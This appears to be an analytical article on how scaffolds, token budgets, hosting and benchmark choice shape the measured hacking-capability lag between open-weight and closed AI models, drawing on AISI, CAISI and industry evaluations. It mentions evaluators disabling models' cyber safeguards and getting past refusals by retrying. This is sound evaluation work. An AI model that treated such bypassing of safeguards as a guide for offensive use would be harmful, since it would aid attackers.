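# How test set-up affects the measured cyber gap between open-weight and closed AI models

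## What a cyber agent score measures and how it can mislead

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) and run or modify the model. Examples are DeepSeek V4-Pro and the GLM models of the Chinese company Z.ai. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude models, only through interfaces its developer controls.

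The difference matters for computer security because the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Nobody can do this for every copy of an open-weight model, and users can often remove its safeguards. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking without human help. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, puts the gap at 4 to 7 months and treats it as time for defenders to prepare (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The research group Epoch AI estimates 6 to 7 months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), and the firm Lyptus Research estimates about 5.7 months (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*).

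These figures are capability lags, meaning the number of months between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model with similar scores. Barry's figure, for instance, means that GLM-5.3 scores about as well as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. The three estimates are close together, which is only modestly reassuring because they all rest on test scores. If evaluators tend to run open-weight models under worse conditions than closed ones, all three estimates will overstate the lag.

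### The tasks and the agent loop

Many of these scores come from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, puzzles that originate in hacking competitions. The solver has to find one or more weaknesses in a piece of software and exploit them to recover a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) assembles 40 such challenges from four competitions. The fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest and almost 25 hours for the hardest. In one challenge, the agent receives the source files of a small login site, which include a username and password and a flawed check of the one-time code. The files contain only a dummy flag, and the real one is on a running server, so the agent has to exploit the flaw as well as find it. An automatic grader gives 1 for the correct string and 0 for anything else.

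A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Its designers planned a route through the network for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a later range with stronger defences and no planned route.

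A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop of actions. The loop in Cybench is typical. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the task description, and the model replies with reasoning and a command. The scaffold runs that command on a computer set up with security tools, adds the output to the memory, and sends the updated memory back to the model for its next command. The loop repeats until the model submits a flag or reaches the round limit.

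Small decisions inside this loop can matter a good deal. The Cybench agent's memory held only the initial prompt and the last three exchanges, so by round 6 the model could no longer see a password it had found in round 2 unless it had copied it into its own notes. This limit would hardly affect a model that keeps good notes, but a longer memory would help one that doesn't.

Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may process in one attempt, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). They usually run each task several times, and can score the results by the average success rate, which is the share of all attempts that succeed, or by pass@k, which is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. A task solved in one attempt out of five counts as a whole task in pass@5 but only a fifth of a task in the average, so the same runs can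 produce different scores and different gaps between models.

### What goes into a score

Each of these scores depends on the scaffold as well as the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agent scores in general and criticizes published results for usually recording only the model. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, the scaffold that Anthropic sells. Most controlled work on scaffolds concerns coding and office-style tasks, so the effects may differ in size for hacking. Scaffolds still affect hacking scores, because a hacking agent runs in the same kind of loop.

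The choice of tasks affects the score just as much. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that D-CIPHER, a system of three cooperating agents, solves 19.0% of one CTF collection, 22.5% of another and 44% of a third when running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The token budget also affects the score. AISI found that about 8% of its cyber tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Lyptus Research measures capability as a time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

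Prompts and extra training also belong on the list, as does hosting, which is easy to overlook. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One provider may let the model process less text at a time, store its parameters at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), or run buggy software. The risk is greatest when evaluators host a model themselves. They can do this only with open-weight models, so these errors will tend to affect open-weight results more than closed ones.

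Weak skills and a poor set-up lower a model's score, and so do refusals, in which the model declines a task because of its safeguards. Leaked solutions can raise a score above what the model would achieve on unfamiliar tasks.

### How uneven testing moves the gap

Suppose that each model has a best performance, the score it would get in the most favourable set-up anyone could build for it. Its shortfall is the distance between that and the score it actually gets. Elicitation is the work of closing the shortfall, by means of a better scaffold, prompt or budget or by further training. Since each measured score equals the best performance minus the shortfall, subtracting the open model's score from the closed model's gives:

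**measured gap = gap at best performance + (open model's shortfall − closed model's shortfall)**

Poor elicitation distorts the measured gap only if it lowers one model's score more than the other's. If both models score 30 points below their best, the gap in points is still correct.

An invented example shows how much the measured gap can be distorted when testers put more effort into one model than the other. Suppose the closed model solves 60% of the tasks and the open one 50% when the set-up is tuned to each, and that either would score 12 points lower without tuning. Suppose also that the best closed models gain 3 points a month, so a 3-point gap equals one month.

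| What the evaluator tunes (invented figures) | Closed model | Open model | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 60 | 50 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Only the closed model | 60 | 38 | 22 | 7.3 |
| Only the open model | 48 | 50 | −2 | none: the open model leads |
| Neither model | 48 | 38 | 10 | 3.3 |

Every row compares the same two models. Tuning only the closed model increases the measured lag from 3.3 months to 7.3, while tuning only the open model eliminates it. If an evaluator tunes neither, both scores are badly wrong, and the measured gap is correct only because tuning happens to improve both models' scores equally in this example.

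Converting the gap into months adds its own error, because the result depends on the assumed rate of progress. If closed models gained 6 points a month, a 22-point gap would equal 3.7 months. AISI avoids this assumption by finding an earlier closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two release dates. But the result then also depends on the older closed models' shortfalls. In the invented case, if the evaluator had tested every earlier closed model in a worse scaffold that cut its score by 6 points, the open model's 50% would match a closed model from 1.3 months ago instead of 3.3. Open-weight developers would seem two months closer only because the older models had been tested in a worse scaffold.

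The measured gap also depends on how much a test underestimates each group of models. AISI says that its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models' maximum capability slightly, because it made no special effort to optimise for them. This would mean the true lag is shorter than 4 to 7 months only if the set-up underestimated the closed models in the comparison by less.

### When a scaffold helps one model more than another

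A change in set-up affects the gap between two models only if it changes their scores by different amounts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many models through common scaffolds. On a set of software-repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower in the second scaffold, so the gap between them stayed at 22 points. o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points between the two scaffolds, so its distance from the other two models depended on the scaffold.

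A simple way to write this down is to split the score of model $M$ in scaffold $H$ into an overall average $\mu$, a model effect $a_M$, a scaffold effect $b_H$ and an interaction $c_{MH}$, which is whatever that scaffold does for that model in particular:

$$S(M,H) = \mu + a_M + b_H + c_{MH}$$

Now take a closed model $C$ and an open one $O$ in the same scaffold and subtract:

$$S(C,H) - S(O,H) = (a_C - a_O) + (c_{CH} - c_{OH})$$

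When two models run in the same scaffold, the scaffold effect cancels out of the difference between their scores, but the interactions remain. Zhang, Xu and colleagues divide the variance of agent scores into model, scaffold and interaction terms, and argue that the scaffold and interaction terms together outweigh the model term when models of similar strength work on long tasks. If each model runs in a different scaffold, the scaffold effects don't cancel either. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, describes a common mistake in which one team tests its model in its best scaffold, another team does the same, and a reader compares the two scores. The difference in scaffolds is then a confound, a difference in test conditions that a reader could mistake for a difference between models.

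There is direct evidence from hacking tests that a scaffold's effect depends on the model, though it is old and covers few tasks. When Zhang, Perry and colleagues gave agents a fuller terminal session or access to web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than in the basic scaffold and GPT-4o did worse. Starace's experiment used newer models but tested them on general assistant tasks. At the harder level, the gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault and drops to 14 if those runs count as failures. One of the scaffolds also had a different set of tools. Even so, the choice of scaffold clearly affected Claude Opus 4.7 more than GPT-5.5.

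Both of those comparisons involve only closed models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite independent monitoring of coding tests in which switching only the scaffold changed the score of GPT-5, a closed model, by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. If the same scaffold were the worst for both, using it would overstate GPT-5's advantage by 4 points compared with testing each model in its best scaffold. Testing GPT-5 in its best scaffold and Kimi in its worst would overstate it by 15.

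They also treat a change of order between MiniMax 2.5 (open-weight) and Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) on SWE-bench Pro as a sign of interaction, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The change resulted from a new search tool that raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. Gains this similar can reverse the order only if the two models were within a tenth of a point of each other, or if just one of them had the tool, which would simply be unequal treatment.

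Some of the reasons lifts differ are mundane. Models sometimes write malformed commands or call tools that do not exist. The penetration-testing survey describes a scaffold, STRIATUM-CTF, that checks every command against a list of valid forms before running it. This check should help a model that often makes such errors a lot, and one that rarely does almost not at all. A scaffold can also do too much. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares set-ups in which the scaffold performs every critical step with others that leave everything to the model. When the scaffold performed every critical step, average scores were highest, but all differences between models were hidden. Leaving everything to the model revealed the differences, but the weakest models' scores then did not separate bad decisions from clumsy file handling.

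There is no standard correction for a published gap, because a crude set-up does not always bias it in the same direction. If weaker models always depended more on their scaffolds, a crude set-up would regularly exaggerate the lag of open-weight models. Some coding results fit this pattern. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a range of 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Starace registered the same expectation before collecting any data, but found that at the harder level the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds.

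### Three questions behind "the gap"

Evaluators who disagree about the size of the gap are sometimes answering different questions. One is how the models compare under identical conditions. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, tests this by using the same scaffold for every model, with no model-specific prompts or retry rules. This makes results easy to reproduce, but the shared scaffold may suit some models better than others. Identical conditions could also mean either equal tokens or equal spending. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a range attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the models were given equal money instead of equal tokens, DeepSeek's model would get about 71 attempts for every one by Opus.

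An evaluation can also try to measure each model's ceiling, the score it reaches after serious work to improve its performance. This calls for a set-up tailored to each model, because a prompt that suits one may serve another badly. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on CTF challenges to estimate the most it could do. A ceiling is always an estimate, since someone may later find a better set-up. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) starts from the difficulty of setting accurate bounds on what AI systems can do in this field. Even though GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, AISI noted that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results, according to Help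 Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The remaining question is what a user with a given skill and budget would get, and the answer can differ sharply from the answers to the other two. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are for the public. A novice who asks a closed model for help with an attack may be refused, and might get further with a weaker open-weight model that complies, even on a mediocre host and in a scaffold downloaded from the internet. A well-funded group can train the open-weight model, build a scaffold around it and pay for thousands of attempts. If the lag is meant to give defenders time to prepare, well-funded groups matter most, and what they could do depends far more on the open-weight model's ceiling than on its score in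 a stock scaffold.

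## Government institutes' head-to-head tests

Scores are easier to compare when one evaluator has run both the open-weight and the closed models. AISI and its American counterpart, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both do this. Between May and July 2026 they published three evaluations, one each and one jointly. In all three, Chinese open-weight models trailed American closed ones. The institutes mostly compared models under identical conditions and report little work to tailor the set-up to the open-weight models, so their results are weaker evidence about what a well-funded group could get such a model to do.

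### Short tasks and a long attack

The 4-to-7-month estimate comes from tests that AISI published in July 2026. They included 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorts these tasks by the experience a human would need. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security background, 25 require one to three years in security, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI compared the models' average success rates.

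GLM-5.2 (June 2026) scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. The match held at all four difficulty levels, so extra successes on easy tasks were not offsetting failures on hard ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark instead places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (August 2025) on AISI's chart, which implies a lag of between five and eight months. Estimating lag from the closest-scoring model is imprecise when the comparison models were released three months apart.

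A limit of 2.5 million tokens is low by AISI's later standards and could lower some models' scores more than others'. AISI therefore repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task on its full set of 96 tasks, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. The low limit probably did not cause the lag, although this check would not have detected a shift of a few weeks.

The other part of the evaluation was the range "The Last Ones", which AISI ran ten times per model with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even at release. V4-Pro's lag on the range must therefore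 be at least seven months, and the upper end of AISI's headline figure describes GLM-5.2 rather than V4-Pro.

AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few ranges, though the other ranges it tested gave broadly similar results. It also notes that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. A scaffold with better memory might fix the second problem but would do little for the first, so the cause matters when estimating the model's ceiling.

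Both kinds of model had the same tasks, attempts and token limits. Other conditions were less equal, or at least harder to check:

- AISI did no elicitation work specific to the open-weight models, as mentioned earlier.
- It ran the open-weight models through hosts other than their developers, and it reports no test of whether those hosts served the models correctly.
- V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering. AISI got round this by trying again a few times, so refusals probably cost the model little.
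- The older closed models may have had fewer full-length runs. When AISI published range results in April 2026, it had 15 runs of Opus 4.5 up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. The July comparison describes its lines as averages over ten runs, so AISI may have added more in between.

The claim that the gap has narrowed is hard to verify. AISI estimates that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed models by 6 to 10 months, but it has not published the details of the internal tests behind that figure. Its use of the 70-task subset in 2026 helps with comparing results over time, but nobody outside AISI can check whether the hosts and scaffolds were equally good in both years. Better hosting alone could make the lag appear to shrink.

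### Scoring models like exam candidates

The American institute, CAISI (2026), found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in April 2026 and concluded that the model trailed the best US models by about 8 months. This figure covers five domains, including hacking. The hacking test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 difficult challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with an overall ability estimate in the last row.

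| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 (partly imputed) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
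| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| Estimated ability | All five | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

The ability estimates come from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It treats the models as candidates and the tasks as exam questions. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model solves the task is

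$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of which model solved which task, giving equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain.

The formula becomes easier to use when written in odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds that model $i$ solves task $j$ are $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, which leaves a ratio that depends only on the two abilities. CAISI stretches the scale so that a difference of 400 points means tenfold odds, as in chess ratings. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4-Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are higher by a factor of

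$$10^{460/400} = 10^{1.15} \approx 14$$

If V4-Pro solves a task 50% of the time (odds of 1 to 1), the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will solve it 93% of the time (odds of about 14 to 1). If V4-Pro solves a task 10% of the time, the formula predicts 61% for GPT-5.5.

The ratio of 14 combines all five domains, so it does not measure the hacking gap specifically. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a hacking benchmark, the scores of 71% and 32% correspond to odds of about 2.4 and 0.47, a ratio of roughly 5. The two ratios do not directly conflict, because an overall percentage includes tasks that both models solve easily and tasks that neither can do, and these pull the ratio towards 1.

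This version of the method also gives each model a single ability score across all benchmarks. V4-Pro beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience, but trails it by 14 points or more on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The 199-point difference in overall ability combines these results and describes none of them well.

The 32% for V4-Pro is less certain than the 71% for GPT-5.5, because CAISI ran V4-Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and imputed its overall score from those results with the same statistical model. Such a method generally estimates each challenge's difficulty from other models' results and V4-Pro's ability from the challenges it attempted, then predicts how often it would solve the rest. The prediction could be off if V4-Pro's strengths and weaknesses differ from those of other models, or if it attempted only a few challenges. CAISI does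 not say how many it attempted.

### Whether CAISI's set-up favoured closed models

CAISI hosted the model more carefully than most evaluators report doing. It ran V4-Pro on rented servers with Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips. It followed DeepSeek's recommendations for the system prompt, sampling settings, context length and maximum reasoning effort, and kept the model's internal reasoning available, as DeepSeek also advises. To check that the installation worked, CAISI reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

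This check would probably reveal serious faults, such as badly damaged parameters or a prompt in the wrong format. It is less informative about hacking, because a GPQA question needs one answer, while a hacking agent issues commands over many rounds and has to keep track of a growing history. A server that garbled some commands or dropped part of a long history could still reproduce the GPQA score.

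For the agentic tests, CAISI gave every model the same scaffold, the basic ReAct agent that comes with the testing toolkit Inspect. ReAct agents alternate between reasoning and action, much like the Cybench loop. CAISI limited each CTF-Archive-Diamond task to 1 million weighted tokens. Because CAISI weights tokens instead of just counting them, this limit is not directly comparable with AISI's 2.5 million.

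By DeepSeek's own figures, V4-Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Most of the disagreement concerns which benchmarks to count. CAISI agrees that the model is roughly level with the best US models on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but V4-Pro falls behind on tests that DeepSeek's report left out, including ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond.

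DeepSeek had an obvious interest in choosing favourable benchmarks, but a sceptic could suspect CAISI of the same, since it is an American agency comparing American models with Chinese ones. Its suite might contain the tests on which open-weight models do worst, and its plain scaffold might suit them less than the scaffolds their developers had in mind. CAISI addresses the first concern in its report, stating that it committed to the overall suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results.

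If so, CAISI didn't drop the benchmarks on which V4-Pro did well. But the suite may still have been unbalanced from the start, and the commitment doesn't cover the scaffold. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Nobody has published a test of whether that set-up lowers V4-Pro's scores more than GPT-5.5's.

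The table contains some evidence that the scaffold doesn't explain the whole gap. V4-Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that needs no hacking or coding agent. That deficit is as large as the ones on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench are also the two benchmarks that CAISI describes as held-out, so some of V4-Pro's largest deficits are on tests whose answers no model is likely to have seen. I still expect a better scaffold to raise V4-Pro's hacking score, but probably not by enough to make DeepSeek's two-month figure correct.

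### Why four to seven months and eight months can both be right

The two institutes measure lag differently. AISI matches models on hacking scores alone, while CAISI combines five domains into one ability scale and compares trends on it over time. AISI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whereas CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, so it groups an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss with the American models.

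The choice of benchmark can more than double the measured hacking gap, even with the same evaluator. In CAISI's late-2025 evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5 led Kimi by 15 points on CVE-Bench, which uses known vulnerabilities in web applications, and by more than 33 points on Cybench, whose solutions are public and can be looked up. On Cybench, gpt-oss scored 49.5%, ahead of both Kimi (40.0%) and the closed Claude Opus 4 (46.9%), but on CVE-Bench Kimi led gpt-oss by 50.5% to 42.2%.

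DeepSeek V4-Pro is the only open-weight model whose lag both institutes measured, and their results are fairly close. In AISI's tests, it was about 5 months behind on short tasks and at least 7 months behind on "The Last Ones". CAISI found it 8 months behind across five domains. Both institutes also found it weaker than Opus 4.6 at hacking. Much of the apparent disagreement between them arises because AISI measured its shortest lag for GLM-5.2, a later model that CAISI's May report does not cover.

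CAISI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the set-up could change the lag it measured. If GPT-5 is near V4-Pro's 800 points, the best US models gained about 460 points in the roughly eight months before GPT-5.5, or 57 points a month. The statistical margin of 28 points on V4-Pro's ability therefore equals only half a month. A better set-up that added 100 points would shorten the lag by almost two months, provided the improvement extended to all five domains. A gain of that size is plausible, since it would raise the success rate on a task from 50% to 64%. If the improvement affected only hacking, overall ability would rise by very roughly a fifth as much, and the lag would shrink by about ten days. CAISI's estimate of 8 months is therefore fairly insensitive to how well it ran the hacking tests, and for the same reason it is a poor guide to the hacking gap.

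### Kimi K3 and the choice of yardstick

In July 2026 the institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot launched the model and a few days before the planned release of its parameters. The institutes used "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. ExploitBench gives the model a vulnerability and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. The last stage is running the attacker's own code on the target (arbitrary code execution).

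The table combines the assessment's results with the average ExploitBench score of the leading US models, as given in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
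| "The Last Ones", complete solves | none reported | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without completing any exploits, so the score evidently includes partial credit. On the range, the US lead is 36 percentage points when measured by steps and 50 to 60 points when measured by complete solves. The better measure depends on the purpose. Partial credit distinguishes between weak models that would otherwise all score zero, but an attacker who gets halfway through a network may gain little. Kimi K3's single complete solve is too little data for a reliable rate, but it shows that the model can finish the attack within 100 million tokens.

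The institutes describe Kimi K3 as significantly below the leading models but don't give a lag in months. AISI's April results allow a rough estimate. On the same range, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22. Kimi K3 scored 17, just above Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier, and this suggests a lag of about five months. The estimate assumes that AISI ran the range the same way in April and July. If it did, Kimi K3 fits the 4-to-7-month pattern, and the difference in scores is large because closed models had improved so quickly since February.

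The test conditions were less even than in the earlier evaluations. The institutes disabled the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability, so the public versions would probably do worse on the same tasks. Kimi K3 kept its safeguards, but these did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so refusals are unlikely to explain much of the gap. The token limit may have lowered Kimi K3's results more, because a model that reasons at length reaches the limit sooner, but the institutes did not test this.

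The institutes also ran only a selective set of tests on Kimi K3, which they attribute to how it was hosted. Its position on CAISI's hacking scale therefore depends on ExploitBench alone, while the US models' positions draw on more tasks from more areas of hacking. CAISI gives Kimi K3 a wider margin of error for this reason, but a margin based on 41 browser tasks cannot account for the possibility that the model is better or worse at other kinds of hacking. On CAISI's scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. The Decoder wrongly describes this as a tenfold increase in the probability, which would be impossible for a model that already solves half of its tasks.

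Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's parameters, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*, so independent testers can now check these results on their own servers. Few are likely to manage it, however, because a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is expensive to host.

### Zero Energy

No open-weight model has a published result on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional research company. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The agent starts with network access but no login details, and is told only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

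AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with one further run lost to an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

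These results reveal little about the gap, even indirectly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score of any model on "The Last Ones", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If a model that strong never solves Zero Energy, current open-weight models would probably fail too. Their failures would show that they are behind GPT-6 Astra, but not by how much. To show the size of the gap, AISI would need to publish how far each failed run got.

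A misconfigured router in the range also complicates later comparisons, because it let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be out of reach at the start. AISI plans to correct this and to test two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. That will make Zero Energy a better test, but an open-weight model that runs only on the corrected version may face a harder task than the Astra models did. To compare them fairly, AISI would need to rerun the Astra models on the corrected version or keep the old version for open-weight models.

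Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, expects open-weight models to reach GPT-6.2 Astra's level of hacking during 2027, Help Net Security reports. He cites AISI reporting that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months. Astra launched in mid-November 2026, so that lag would put the date between March and May 2027. CAISI's estimate of 8 months would put it in July 2027, still well within Haigh's forecast. The bigger uncertainty is whether a lag measured on easier tests will hold after a jump in closed models' abilities. AISI cautioned in July 2026 that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

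## Comparisons by developers, security firms and independent testers

Model developers and security firms also compare open-weight and closed models, and together they cover more models than the government institutes do. Many of their tables combine scores from laboratories that used different scaffolds and budgets. Nearly all of these testers also sell a model, hosting service or security product that a favourable result would help promote.

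### Tracing CyberGym scores

CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. The agent receives a project's source code and a short description of a known flaw, and must write an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. *CyberGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that the best combination of agent and model solved about 20% of the tasks. Several developers now report more than 80%.

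The tasks come in four levels, each giving the agent more information than the last. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, GPT-4.1 in the OpenHands scaffold solved 3.45% of tasks at level 0, 9.36% at level 1 and 17.12% at level 3. The public leaderboard ranks level 1 results separately.

The table shows who ran the test behind each of twelve scores. The first five appear in a single chart in *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026), the next three in Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026), and the last four in Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics*.

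| Model | Score | Scaffold | Attempts and budget | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Cyber (closed) | 85.6% | not given | not given | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 83.1% | not given | not given | Anthropic |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 82.9% | Claude Code | up to 4 hours, no turn limit | Li and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 80.6% | Claude Code | up to 4 hours, no turn limit | Li and colleagues |
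| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open) | 70.7% | Claude Code | up to 4 hours, no turn limit | Li and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 84.8% | Atuin | one run per task | Tencent Xuanwu Lab |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 84.0% | Atuin | one run per task | Tencent Xuanwu Lab |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 68.7% | Claude Code | pass@1 | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 68.4%, with patching | not named | 697 tasks, about 89 turns each | Fireworks AI |
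| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | 53.7%, with patching | not named | as above | Fireworks AI |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 47.6%, with patching | not named | as above | Fireworks AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 5.9%, with patching | not named | as above | Fireworks AI |

Li and colleagues are a seven-person team that trains open-weight models for hacking and openly opposes the limits that closed developers put on access. They had no access to the two closed models in their chart, so they used scores "reported by their developers". They cite the same reference for these scores as for Meta's safety evaluation of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, so they seem to have taken them from a competitor's report. They ran all the open-weight models themselves in the same version of Claude Code. Their chart therefore gives a controlled comparison of Kimi K3 with GLM-5.3 but not with Mythos Preview, and they describe the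 comparison with closed models as approximate.

In this chart, Kimi K3 trails GPT-5.5 Cyber by 2.7 points and Mythos Preview by 0.2. With 1,507 tasks, chance alone could move each score by about 2 points in either direction. Changing the scaffold can move a score much further. GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% when its developer, Z.ai, ran it in Claude Code and 84.0% in Atuin, Tencent's system of coordinated specialised agents. If a better scaffold raised Kimi K3's score by a fifth as much, it would pass GPT-5.5 Cyber's reported score. GPT-5.5 Cyber might also gain from a better scaffold, but nobody can say by how much without knowing which one OpenAI used.

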